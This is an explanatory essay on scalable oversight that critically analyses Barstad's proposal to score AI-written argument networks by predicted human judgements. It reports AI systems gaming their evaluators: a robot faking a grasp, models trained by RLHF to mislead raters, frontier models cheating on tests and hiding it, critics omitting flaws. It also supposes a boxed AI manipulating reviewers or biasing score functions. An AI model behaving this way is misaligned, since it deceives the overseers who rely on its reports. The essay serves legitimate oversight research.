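# Using untrusted AI to decide which human judgements of AI work can be trusted

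## The problem of needing AI help to judge AI

Companies use human judgement to train AI systems. People say which of a system's outputs are better, and training pushes the system towards outputs like those. This works only where people can tell which outputs are better. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI on work that people struggle to judge *scalable oversight*, and many proposed solutions give the human judge an AI assistant. Tor Økland Barstad goes further and proposes that AIs write the programs that decide which human judgements to rely on. All of these ideas share the problem that people who don't trust the AI that does the work may have just as little reason to trust the AI that helps to check it.

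### How human ratings train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score, called the *reward*, but for most useful work nobody can write down a formula for that score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) based the reward on human judgements instead. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a program playing an Atari game, and marked the clip they preferred. A separate neural network, the *reward model*, adjusted its scores until they predicted the contractors' choices, while the main model trained to maximise those scores. Rating and training ran at the same time, so the contractors kept seeing new behaviour and their ratings kept correcting the reward model. With a language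 model, written answers replace the clips.

A formula called the Bradley–Terry model links the scores to the choices. If the reward model gives clip A the score r(A) and clip B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. A lead of 1 predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 predicts 95%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater picks at random, since people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. Random mistakes average out over many comparisons, but a mistake that most raters make in the same direction does not, and it looks the same in the data as a preference.

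The reward model is meant to save human labour. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an account of the same research, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. A person made these in less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. The reward model scored nearly all of the robot's behaviour without a person ever seeing it.

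### Why optimisation finds outputs that only look good

OpenAI's account also describes training a robot to grasp an object while raters watched through a single camera. The robot learned to hold its empty hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. This behaviour can arise without any intent to deceive, because the raters mistook these clips for successes and training then produced more of them. *When your AIs deceive you* concludes from this case that RLHF can encourage any bad behaviour that looks better to the evaluators than it is. Once someone had noticed the trick, OpenAI had a simple fix, which was to add thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

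Optimisation turns up such outputs because it searches for high scores, and an output can score highly either by being good or by benefiting from the scorer's mistake. Suppose that one output in a thousand has a flaw that raters miss and that makes it look better than any sound output. A single draw will almost never have the flaw, but someone who draws a thousand outputs and keeps the one with the highest score will end up with a flawed output 63% of the time. With five thousand draws, the figure is over 99%. The raters are no worse than before, but keeping the highest score selects for their mistakes. This push to raise a score by any available means, including the scorer's mistakes, is called *optimisation pressure*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives a reason to expect more of it as reinforcement learning grows, namely that tracking the grader is a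 reliable way to score well under almost any reward function.

Goodhart's law is the general rule that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, credit the modern wording to Hoskin in 1996 and many of the ideas to Campbell in 1969 and Goodhart in 1975. They measured the effect by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for the human raters, so that they knew the true score of every output, and then optimising against an imperfect copy. The true score at first rose roughly as the square root of the distance that training had moved the model from its starting point, then fell as optimisation continued. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, reprint a starker case from Atari, in which experimenters froze a reward model and trained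 a new player against it. The player's score from the reward model climbed while its score in the game fell sharply.

More ratings help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the attainable gain grows roughly as √(min{log M, K}), where M is the number of human comparisons and K is how far training may move the model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). Their formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very closely. Taken at face value, it implies that ten times as many comparisons would raise the attainable gain by only about 9%. It also implies that K should grow no faster than the logarithm of M, because training further than that risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

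All of this concerns the gap between the reward model and the rater. In these experiments the rater is right by definition, but real raters can be wrong, so there is also a gap between what people approve of and what is correct. Extra ratings from the same people do nothing to close it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers to test the finished system against human judgements held back from training, as well as with adversarial prompts and safety tests. This is sound advice for finding the reward model's errors, but the held-back judgements have the same blind spots as those used in training.

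Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the gap between approval and correctness directly. They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge either short computer programs or answers to questions about long texts, and compared the verdicts with the known right answers. RLHF made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong work as right rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. People with a whole day would presumably have caught more errors, but few raters get that long.

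Current models still exploit their graders, though some do so far less than others. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not acknowledge it when asked. By December, rates varied widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the safety firm Gray Swan found cheating in 0.8% of scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and in 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low figure is progress, but it includes only the cheating that the testers' methods could recognise, and the ability to recognise cheating is what is in question.

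### Giving the judge an assistant

A small episode from November 2026 shows why people want AI help and why it is awkward to use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 on tasks with tempting shortcuts, and the grader marked some attempts as cheating. After reading the model's explanations, peralice took these flags for bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the grader was right. The explanations gave numbers slightly different from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did. The human judge had nearly rejected correct assistance because the work under review was more persuasive.

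Researchers have worked out several forms of assistance, three of which come up throughout the literature.

- In *critique*, which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a model writes comments on the flaws in an output and the human judge reads them before rating it.
- In *debate*, a proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems argue against each other in short turns, each trained to win, and a human decides which of them said the most true and useful things.
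- In *recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed, people use ratings to train an assistant on a narrow task, use that assistant to help them rate a more capable system on a wider task, and repeat.

In experiments, AI critics have had some success in helping people find flaws. But a critic's output is also AI output, and somebody has to judge it. Irving and colleagues anticipated this regress, in which an answer can have a flaw too subtle for a person to detect, the description of that flaw can also be flawed, and so on. Saunders and colleagues deliberately used the same model to write the answers and to criticise them, so that the critic would have access to any information the model had about its own mistakes. As a result, the critic can't detect mistakes that the model has no information about.

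### The circularity objection

Put as an argument, the worry goes like this.

1. On some questions that matter, people without help cannot reliably tell a good answer from a bad one.
2. The only help strong enough to change that comes from AI systems that people do not already trust.
3. Such help makes people's judgements more reliable only if they have grounds to trust it.
4. Any method that gave people grounds to trust the help would also give them grounds to trust the AI's answers directly.
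5. So AI help is either useless, because people have no grounds to trust it, or unnecessary, because they could have trusted the answers in the first place.

The objection to Barstad's proposal is that if people could trust an AI to pick out good human judgements, they could trust it to give good answers directly. Barstad disagrees, stating in *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* that getting AIs to produce programs for this task does not depend on already having honest systems.

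Premise 1, about the limits of unaided judges, is hard to deny for some kinds of work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. Their main example is deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a new AI system is safe. The objection has little force where success can be checked mechanically, as with a mathematical proof. Bowkis and colleagues also lend some support to premise 2, that only untrusted AI could supply enough help. They expect that choosing and training judges more carefully, building better interfaces and structuring deliberation among experts will fall short.

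That leaves premises 3 and 4, and both of them turn on the word "trust".

### Three things that trust can mean

People who say they trust an assistant may mean that its aims are good and it is not covertly working towards something else. They may mean that it is competent. Leike and colleagues have this sense in mind when they describe users leaving more and more detail to automated systems once they are confident that the systems can do the job. Or they may mean only that a particular output is right, whatever the system's aims and general ability.

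An AI's aims, its competence and the correctness of its output can easily vary separately. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI researchers with no hidden aims could still produce a convincing and badly wrong safety assessment, because training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Conversely, a critic with terrible aims might point to a bug in a program, and a programmer can confirm the bug by running the code, without holding any opinion about the critic. Competence also varies from job to job. Leike and colleagues imagine an AI that writes a fantasy novel and an assistant that summarises the plot and checks the spelling for the human judge, which most educated people could do even though few of them could write the novel.

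If trust means good aims, premise 4 is plausible, since an AI that sincerely tried to help would presumably also try to answer well. But premise 3 is then doubtful, because the programmer made good use of a critic whose aims were bad. If trust means that the particular output is right, premise 3 is almost trivially true, but premise 4 becomes the substantial claim that people can never establish that a piece of help is correct unless they can establish equally well that the answer is correct. The objection is appealing partly because it switches between these two meanings of trust.

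A programmer can confirm a bug that an AI critic reports, but cannot confirm that the critic has reported every bug. A critic with bad aims could list nine harmless bugs and leave out a harmful one. Critics can also omit flaws without having bad aims. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that models could recognise some flaws in their own answers that they did not describe to the human judge. OpenAI's long-run goal was assistants that people can trust with all the intellectual labour of evaluation, which would require trusting them in every sense.

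### Where an escape might lie

Denying premise 4 requires an *asymmetry*, some respect in which judging or scoring a thing is easier or safer than producing it. Researchers often describe this as a contrast between *evaluation* (deciding whether a given answer is good) and *generation* (producing the answer). The oldest candidate is that checking a piece of work may take less effort than doing it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume this for many tasks, and Saunders and colleagues need a version of it for critiques, that judging a critique is simpler than judging the work.

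Barstad's proposal draws on two other candidates. First, people may be able to test a scorer where they cannot test an answer, because a scorer is a program they can run on as many cases as they like. Second, a short program written under tight restrictions on its form may leave less room for deception than free text does.

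## A proposal to score arguments by predicted human judgements

Barstad set out the proposal in a series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long discussed AI safety. The series began in June 2022 with *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, and the main account, *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, appeared on 13 December 2022. The scheme has not been implemented. Barstad describes what its central score should depend on, but gives no algorithm for computing it and reports no experiments.

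Under this proposal, an AI breaks an argument into small steps, other programs predict what people would think of each step, and a *score function* combines these predictions into a single number. People would rely on the conclusion only if the number is high and no AI can get an equally high number for an argument for the opposite conclusion.

### A contained AI with unknown aims

Barstad writes the posts as dialogues with an imaginary friend who raises objections. The posts imagine that developers have built an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can). The developers know that it is far more capable than they are, but they don't know what it is trying to achieve. They keep it in a "box", on computers with no internet connection. The friend doubts that a box could contain the AGI. Barstad shares the worry but sets it aside for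 the sake of argument.

An AI like this would be very good at predicting what its developers want to see. If they asked it for the code of a safe AI, they would get something that looked excellent whether or not it was safe. For some requests, such as Barstad's example of proving a mathematical conjecture, it is much harder to pass off a failure as a success. The plan is to find more requests of this kind and to use each program that people verify to help verify the next. Barstad hopes to bring the total risk well below 50%, though not to zero.

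Barstad does not offer the scheme as a first choice. If it were one, that would be a poor target. *AGI-assisted Alignment*, Barstad's short description of the series, gives two reasons to work on it: people may not have solved alignment by the time the first superintelligent AI arrives, and even if they think they have, they might want another layer of assurance. In a later comment, Barstad described the scenario behind most of this thinking, in which an AI becomes superintelligent quickly and the one or few teams that have it get days or months before the technology spreads. This scenario helps explain features of the scheme that would otherwise look extravagant, such as the huge amount of computing it needs.

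In this scenario the developers might ask for the code of an AI that answers questions honestly, together with an argument that the code does what they asked. They would read neither at first. If the argument scored well, they would run the new AI on separate, isolated hardware next to AIs built in other ways, and see whether they all gave the same answers.

### Splitting an argument into steps

*What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* is the easiest place to see why the scheme has so many parts, because in it Barstad starts with a deliberately bad idea and repairs it bit by bit. Barstad abandoned the document and labels it an outdated, half-finished draft, so it is better evidence of the reasoning behind the scheme than of its final form.

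Barstad proposes splitting a superintelligent AI's mathematical proofs into small steps and using programs to predict how people would judge each step. Barstad rejects having mathematicians check the proofs themselves, because the AI could then communicate directly with people it might manipulate, and checking a long proof could take years. Programs could predict the mathematicians' verdicts instead, but nobody could easily test a prediction about a verdict that takes years to reach. Each step should therefore be small enough for a person to check in one sitting, preferably in 3 to 30 minutes. Barstad's December post allows 30 to 60 minutes or more, since a reviewer may have to learn several terms before judging even a small step.

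The result is an *argument network*. Each node contains either an assumption, which a reviewer can accept or reject, or an inference, which consists of assumptions, a conclusion and the reasons the conclusion follows from them. The conclusion of one node can be an assumption of another. The network records these links explicitly so a program can trace them. Terms that need explaining come with definitions, and markings show which noun each pronoun refers to.

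Reviewers judge each node separately, preferably without knowing what the whole network is about. Suppose the final conclusion is P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A reviewer would at most judge whether it follows from the few statements on the screen, not whether it is true.

A strict score function could also require every node to fit one of a set of allowed templates. Barstad's toy template is the syllogism "Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, therefore Socrates is mortal", in which only the names of the things and categories can change. Barstad would rather list the allowed forms of argument than the forbidden ones, and wants a short list of general templates.

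It may not be possible to split important arguments up like this. The imaginary friend compares the task to answering a child who keeps asking "why?", where each answer contains several new things to explain. Barstad replies that the network does not need to retrace how the AI found its answer. To establish Pythagoras's theorem, for example, an AI could write a program that proves theorems, then argue step by step that the program works. The network can also be extremely wasteful, because people will read few or none of its nodes. Only a small fraction of the possible arguments for a claim need to split well, since the AI can search for those.

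These replies are fairly convincing for mathematics and software, where a program can do much of the work and terms have exact meanings. For vaguer subjects, Barstad suggests using firm steps for almost the whole argument and as few vague ones as possible. But Bowkis and colleagues were worried about deciding whether a body of evidence shows that an AI is safe, and in that case all the difficulty may lie in the few vague steps.

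### Predicting what reviewers would say

A *predicted judgement* is a forecast of how a particular person would answer a question about one step. The predictor receives the step and some information about the person. Barstad allows the predictor to work in any way, to be uncertain, and sometimes to make no forecast, but requires that it not be overconfident or biased.

Prediction keeps AI-written text away from real people and allows predicted reviews of networks with far more steps than people could read. The score function can also specify the conditions of the review. The draft suggests predicting what people would say after a reminder of errors common in this kind of step, after a minimum time for thought, or with high blood sugar. In the distant future, Barstad would like to predict the answers of idealised people who are more intelligent and rational than anyone alive. Nobody could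 test those predictions directly, because no such people would exist.

Besides agreeing or disagreeing with a step, reviewers might report how sure they are, for example by saying that they are wrong about 1% of the time when they feel this confident. They might also rank two steps by how confident they are in each. They would also answer questions about the quality of a step, which Barstad calls *meta-questions*, such as whether it relies on an assumption missing from its list, whether it runs several inferences together, and whether a term still has more than one plausible meaning after they have read its definition. These questions are meant to catch networks that the AI has put together wrongly from steps that are individually fine. Barstad expects that a program able to predict agreement could predict these answers about as easily.

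### How the score function would weigh the answers

The score function depends first on whether reviewers would agree with each node, and how confidently. Barstad wants it to give more weight to reviewers who are hard to fool, and proposes to find them by predicting how easily an AI could convince each person of contradictory claims. Someone who avoids contradiction by always answering "I don't know" would not count as hard to fool.

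A harder case is someone who is firmly and consistently wrong. An AI could convince this person of only one side of a question, so they would look hard to fool. Having people judge steps without knowing the topic helps a bit, because they can't easily defend a favourite conclusion they can't see. It doesn't help when the false belief is itself one of the assumptions they are shown.

Barstad also suggests looking for patterns of disagreement that signal a problem. Even if 99% of the careful reviewers accept a step, the objections would be a warning if fewer than 0.1% of them object on most other steps.

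The structure of the network also matters, because a long chain has more steps that could be wrong, while a conclusion with several independent lines of support can still hold if one fails. Barstad sketches a simulation that combines these factors. The score function estimates the chance that each node is wrong, then repeatedly draws a random set of nodes to fail and checks whether the conclusion still follows from the rest. The score is the proportion of runs in which it does.

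For a single chain, this means multiplying probabilities. If each of five steps has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole chain has a chance of 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With 1,000 steps at 99.9% each, the chance is only about 37%. Two independent five-step chains to the same conclusion raise the 77% to about 95%, but if both chains contain the same mistake in different words, the second adds very little. This is a *shared error*, a mistake common to several judgements that comparing them does not reveal. Barstad says that the score function should allow for such dependencies, but estimating them is hard, and an overly optimistic estimate will make a large network look much safer than it is.

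Another problem is that the proportion of people who agree with a step is not the probability that the step is right. If 95% of reviewers accept it, the chance that it is correct might be 99.9% in arithmetic and 60% in a subject where most people share a misconception. Somebody would have to work out how to convert agreement into probability separately for each kind of step, using cases with known answers.

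### Predictable errors and predictable successes

The proposal assumes that a program can predict when people will judge well. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make systematic, predictable errors that can even be described compactly. Barstad more or less agrees, but points out that the same is true of what people get right. Whether an argument misleads someone depends on the person, the subject, the type of argument and how it is presented. For some combinations of these, people are nearly always right. A score function could count agreement only in those cases, even if that meant leaving out many good judgements to avoid the bad ones.

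Barstad compares this to magicians who set rules for other magicians. Magic tricks are numerous but depend on far fewer techniques, so a few good rules would stop most of them. For example, the rules could require the performer to use a particular ball and cup, use only one hand, bring no cards, and accept slow-motion cameras at several angles. A superintelligent AI might understand how people are fooled better than people do, and this knowledge would be as useful for writing rules as for breaking them.

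The comparison makes it plausible that restrictions can help a lot, even against a much more skilful opponent. But magicians already know most of the techniques they need to forbid, whereas people in Barstad's scenario do not. In the full scheme, AIs would therefore also propose the score functions, within limits that people set. This again raises the question of why anyone should trust what the AIs propose, and Barstad's test for contradictions is a large part of the answer.

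### Wiggle room and reach

A score function has *wiggle room* if contradictory conclusions can both get high scores. Barstad introduces the idea with an example about prime numbers, given here in slightly tightened form. To argue that 97 is not prime, an AI must supply two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 97. No such numbers exist, so even a very clever AI can't produce an acceptable argument. A rule that accepted any persuasive essay about 97 would have a lot of wiggle room.

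*Reach* is the range of questions on which some argument can earn a high score. In symbols, let s(N) be the score of network N, and t the lowest score that counts as high. Then, for a claim X,

- there is wiggle room on X if some network N₁ for X and some network N₂ for not-X both have s(N₁) ≥ t and s(N₂) ≥ t;
- X is within reach if at least one such network exists, for either side.

The test is to ask an AI for its best argument for X and then its best argument for not-X. If both score highly, the score function cannot be trusted on this question, because one of the conclusions must be false. If neither does, the method cannot settle the question. If only one does, that is some evidence for its conclusion. Barstad wants the scheme to "fail visibly" by rewarding AIs for showing that they can deceive the scorer.

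A successful pair of contradictory arguments proves that there is wiggle room. Failure to find a pair is much weaker evidence that there is none, because the AI might not have tried hard enough. An AI that wanted people to believe X could argue as well as it can for X and feebly for not-X. The test therefore needs AIs that try to get as many points as possible on every request. When the imaginary friend asks how to obtain such an AI, Barstad jokes that this is an exercise for the reader. *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* lists it among the prerequisites and says that obtaining one would be trivial given unlimited ability to train AIs, but that the real difficulty is unknown. This is a large gap, since the scheme is meant for an AI whose aims are unknown.

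Competition may fill part of this gap. Barstad would give one AI a network written by another and reward it for adding high-scoring nodes that contradict something in the original. AIs could also bet on what they or their rivals could achieve, such as building a network with at least a certain score, and lose points for overconfidence. Betting would make it unnecessary to build every network. Competition helps only if at least one of the AIs really tries to earn points, but this is a weaker assumption than that all of them do.

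Reach matters because low wiggle room is easy to get on its own. A function that gives every network a score of zero never gives high scores to contradictory conclusions, but it is useless. A function that gives high scores only to conclusions its designer likes is worse, because it can have plenty of reach and no wiggle room. To rule out such functions, Barstad relies on restrictions on how AIs may write them.

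### A toy example with two score functions

This example uses invented numbers to show how a change of score function might affect the test. Let X be the claim that a program, P, never deletes a file outside its own folder. One AI writes a five-step network for X (steps X1 to X5) and another writes a five-step network for not-X (steps N1 to N5). A predictor then estimates how many people would agree with each step.

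| Step | What the step states | Agreement, all reviewers | Agreement, hard-to-fool reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | P deletes files only through a routine called D | 92% | 98% |
| X2 | Before each deletion, D looks up where the file is stored | 90% | 97% |
| X3 | D stops if the file is outside P's folder | 93% | 99% |
| X4 | No file can move between the check and the deletion | 82% | 96% |
| X5 | So P never deletes a file outside its folder | 89% | 97% |
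| N1 | When P closes, it removes every shortcut in its folder | 95% | 98% |
| N2 | Some of these shortcuts lead to files elsewhere | 93% | 97% |
| N3 | To remove a shortcut is to remove what it leads to | 84% | 38% |
| N4 | To remove a file is to delete it | 91% | 96% |
| N5 | So P sometimes deletes a file outside its folder | 88% | 96% |

A lax score function counts all reviewers and passes a network if at least 80% of them would agree with each step. The lowest agreement on any step is 82% in the network for X and 84% in the network for not-X, so both pass. Users can tell from this that the lax function has wiggle room, without knowing anything about P.

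A strict score function counts only the hard-to-fool reviewers, requires 95% agreement, and rejects any network with an undefined term. The network for X still passes, with agreement of at least 96%. The network for not-X fails at N3, because most of the hard-to-fool reviewers notice that deleting a shortcut leaves the file where it was. It would have failed anyway because it never defines "remove", and its argument works only if that word changes meaning.

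Suppose that people try both functions on 100 claims about software. The lax function gives a high score to at least one side on 90 of them, but it passes both sides on 30 of these, which leaves 60 claims with a single winner. The strict function has half that reach, at 45 claims, and passes both sides on one, which leaves 44. One of the lost claims might be that P is safe for beginners, because nobody can define "safe" and "beginner" precisely enough. Others will have good arguments that just miss the threshold, as the network for X would have done if X4 had scored 94%.

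The 44 are probably still worth more than the 60, because a function that passes both sides on a third of the claims within its reach has presumably also passed some bad arguments that happened to go unopposed.

Even the strict function could go wrong. Suppose careful reviewers shared the common misconception about shortcuts, so that 97% of them accepted N3 even with "remove" defined, while slight doubts about X4 meant that only 94% accepted it. The false claim, N3, would then pass and the true one, X4, would fail, so there would be no contradiction to find. Barstad's test catches errors that let both sides through, but not errors that consistently favour one side.

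### Testing the predictors

This example took the predictions as given, but someone has to establish that they are accurate. Barstad points out that a person answering a question is a kind of experiment, so a tester can record the prediction, ask the person, and compare the answer with the prediction.

The predictors must cover steps written by a superintelligent AI, but Barstad does not want to show people much of that material in case it manipulates them. The tests therefore leave out some of the cases that matter most. Barstad suggests starting with steps from human-written arguments, then moving on to AI-written steps that seem harmless, such as pure mathematics. Reviewers of the AI-written steps could work in isolation for a limited period, with no internet access and little contact with the people who operate the AI. Another option is to build several predictors on different principles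 and use a prediction only when they all agree, although this does not protect against an error they share.

Barstad proposes *Bayes-games* for the cases that nobody can test. Two AIs bet against each other on the results of experiments, and especially on how people will answer questions, with one AI's gain being the other's loss. A confident bet wins more if it is right and loses more if it is wrong, and each AI can bet against its rival's predictions when it thinks they are mistaken.

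Barstad does not give a formula for the points. A standard rule with the right property scores each forecaster by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that occurred. Suppose people agree with a kind of step 90% of the time. An AI that always forecasts 90% agreement will average −0.33 points per question, and one that always forecasts 99% will average −0.47. If the loser gives the winner the difference, the overconfident AI loses an average of 0.14 points per question.

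In the more elaborate versions, the AIs submit whole prediction functions, or general statements from which a computer can derive predictions. They might also have to predict other data from the same experiment, such as video or brain scans of the person answering. Each additional prediction gives the rival another chance to expose an inconsistency.

The imaginary friend objects that the AIs may be able to guess which experiments nobody will ever run, and then have no reason to predict their results accurately. Barstad accepts this and proposes also rewarding short programs. For example, programmers might compete to write a function for the area of a square, with tests that cover only sides between 3.2 and 4.77. A programmer who wants the function to return 43 for a side of 10 will pass every test, but needs extra code for the exception. An honest programmer just multiplies the side by itself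 and wins with a shorter function. Barstad would also sometimes tell the AIs that the testable range is larger than it is, or make it smaller and see whether their predictions change.

This works well for squares because a short, correct rule exists, but nobody knows a short rule for what people will say about an argument. A good predictor of human judgement would probably be a very large program, and adding one more exception would barely lengthen it. Barstad concedes that rewarding brevity does not always work, and that it can even force a program to fit the tested cases at the expense of the untested ones.

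High average accuracy in tests would not show that the predictor is reliable either. The AI that writes the arguments is under optimisation pressure to find steps that the predictor overrates, and these may be nothing like the steps in the tests. A reader who commented on *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* made the general point that if a program checks a superintelligent AI's output, the AI may find a flaw in the program that people cannot see. The contradiction test gives some protection, because an AI that can exploit the predictor to argue for X can often do the same for not-X, though this again assumes that the AI tries to do so.

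### How the scheme differs from debate

The proposal most similar to Barstad's is debate, in which Irving and colleagues suggested having two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Barstad compared the two in a comment, but warned that the comparison was not based on a confident understanding of debate. Barstad thought that debate might need less computing power, would be simpler to get working, and might be better suited to AIs of roughly human ability. Barstad also thought that argument networks, if they could be made to work, might give stronger assurance against trickery and perhaps handle more complicated arguments.

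A debate follows one path through an argument, since each side answers the other's last point and most possible points never come up. The judge has to follow the whole exchange, so Irving and colleagues wanted debates to be short and to reach a stage where further statements would no longer change the judge's mind. An argument network contains every step, but no reviewer needs to keep more than one in mind. The disadvantage is that the AI has to write out all the steps, including thousands that nobody would have disputed.

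Both proposals involve predicting human judgements. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to stand in for the judge in most debates, because human time is expensive. They also hoped that studying legal arguments would show when debate leads to the truth. Barstad would go much further and search systematically for the people, forms of argument and styles of presentation that make it hardest to fool anyone.

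Barstad knew of no equivalent in debate to measuring wiggle room. Debate comes a little closer than this suggests, because the two debaters already argue for opposing answers. But such a debate produces a winner even when the judge would have believed either side if it had argued slightly better. Barstad's test can also end with both sides passing or with neither, and in both cases people learn not to rely on the result.

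Debate has the advantage that a debater who knows where a flaw is can point to it. Barstad's reviewers have to notice the flaw in a single step without help, and they may not know what the step is for. This makes some flaws hard to see. In the toy example, N1 and N4 are each reasonable on their own, and the problem comes from using "remove" in two senses. Barstad recognised this difficulty in *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* and suggested having rival AIs look for questions that would make a reviewer aware of such a shift, if necessary by quoting several steps at once. This would make the scheme more reliable and also much more similar to debate.

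## The argument that AI-written score functions escape the circle

Letting AIs write the score functions creates a problem that Barstad's test for contradictions can't solve by itself. In the toy example, the lax score function passed arguments both for and against X, the claim that program P never deletes a file outside its own folder. An AI could remove this contradiction by adding a rule that rejects every argument for not-X. The rigged function would have no wiggle room on X and would give the same result as the strict function, which rejected the case for not-X because careful reviewers had noticed a mistake in it. But the rigged function is worthless, because it would reject arguments for not-X even if P had deleted files outside its folder.

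In *Tor Okland Barstad's Shortform*, a page of short notes, Barstad concedes that the proposal looks circular. Barstad answers that people can score AI-written score functions safely and robustly during training, and can look for contradictions between score functions as well as between arguments. Much of the detail is in Barstad's comments replying to two alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Charlie Steiner.

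### Three ways to avoid contradictions

Barstad lists three ways for a score function to end up with low wiggle room.

- It can *track reliable judgements*, by counting people's agreement only under conditions in which they tend to be right.
- It can *contain intelligence*, meaning enough reasoning of its own to work out which conclusions to favour. In the extreme case, an AI submits a copy of itself as the score function and passes only arguments for conclusions it likes.
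- It can have *built-in bias*, like the rigged function, whose code simply favours one answer.

A function that tracks reliable judgements without error must have low wiggle room, because it passes only true conclusions and these never contradict each other. The rigged function shows that the reverse is false. Barstad's argument therefore works by elimination. Write L for low wiggle room, R for tracking reliable judgements, I for intelligence inside the function and B for built-in bias. Then

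- R implies L;
- L implies R, I or B;
- so if people can rule out I and B, L implies R.

Barstad does not expect to rule out anything with certainty, and usually talks about raising the probability that a score function is reliable given that it has low wiggle room. The relevant probability is for the functions that AIs submit, not for one drawn at random. The AIs compete for points, so if the restrictions allow even one biased function that scores higher than every reliable one, a capable AI will find it and submit it. The restrictions therefore have to exclude biased functions or ensure that they score lower than a reliable one.

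### What each restriction is for

People would set the rule for scoring the AI-written score functions, and *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* calls this rule a *second-level score function*. Barstad gives no formula for it, but a main part is a penalty for long code, together with a low maximum length. Short code leaves little room for intelligence or for a long list of favoured conclusions.

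In the toy example, suppose people test each function on the same 100 claims about software. A function gains 1 point for each claim on which exactly one side passes, loses 10 for each claim on which both sides pass, and loses 3 for each rule in its code.

| Score function | Rules | Claims with one winner | Claims where both sides pass | Second-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 1 | 60 | 30 | −243 |
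| Lax, with 30 special rules | 31 | 90 | 0 | −3 |
| Strict | 3 | 44 | 1 | 25 |
| Strict, with 1 special rule | 4 | 45 | 0 | 33 |

The lax function scores badly because of its 30 contradictions. An AI could remove them with 30 special rules, each naming a claim and rejecting one side of it, but the strict function scores better with three general rules. This is the effect Barstad wants. But the best function in the table is biased, because the strict function still passes both sides of one claim, and an AI can gain 8 points by adding a special rule against whichever side it chooses.

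Barstad expects a length penalty to favour functions with as little bias as possible, ideally none, because a general rule should remove more wiggle room than a biased one for the same amount of code. In this example, the penalty discourages bias on many conclusions but deducts little for a single exception. An AI with bad aims may care about only one conclusion, for example that its design for a new AI is safe. A penalty of more than 11 points per rule would outweigh the gain from this exception, but it would also discourage honest rules that prevent a single contradiction.

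As another remedy, Barstad suggests letting a rival AI simplify the function and show that only a small fraction of its conclusions change. The special rule would fail this test, since deleting it affects only one claim out of 45. A good rule against a rare fallacy might fail it too. Barstad calls the idea crude and does not develop it.

A program that predicts human judgements is probably enormous, so if its code counted towards the length limit, no useful score function would be short enough. Barstad therefore lets score functions call *outside predictors*, whose code and computing time do not count. Score functions could also call outside programs that measure simple properties of a step, such as its length or average sentence length.

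These calls can also introduce bias. In Barstad's example, an AI is trying to convince people that P = NP. It writes a short function that asks the predictor how reviewers would answer the question "Is it concluded here that P≠NP?" and subtracts points whenever the predicted answer is yes. Barstad would prevent this by restricting score functions to questions from a human-written list, such as whether a statement is clear. A limit on the number of questions, perhaps 40, should also help, because a function that needs nearly all of them to catch general faults in arguments can't spare any to favour a particular conclusion.

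If the list is not good enough, AIs could propose more questions. A predictor would then estimate whether people would find each new question at least as general and unsuspicious as those on the list. This saves people a lot of work, but it relies on their ability to recognise a suspicious question, and an AI might be able to word a loaded question so that it looks innocent.

Barstad also suggests restricting the code itself. People may not know how to write a good score function, but he thinks they can often outline what one should look like. They would give the AIs a *function builder*, a kit of human-made building blocks and rules for combining them, or a nearly finished function with a few gaps. The AIs might have to use only these blocks, or incur a higher length penalty for code of their own. In the simplest version, they could choose only the values of a few settings. With three settings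 of ten possible values each, there would be 1,000 possible functions, few enough to examine every one.

Finally, no part of the function should receive information that reveals what the argument supports. The part that scores a step might receive the name of the step's template and the predicted answers to some questions, but not the step's text. The part that scores the whole network might receive the steps' scores and the links between steps, but not the topic. Barstad also proposes that AIs compete to write programs that remove as much content as possible from the score function's input. People could measure success by whether any AI can still guess from a part's input which side the network supports.

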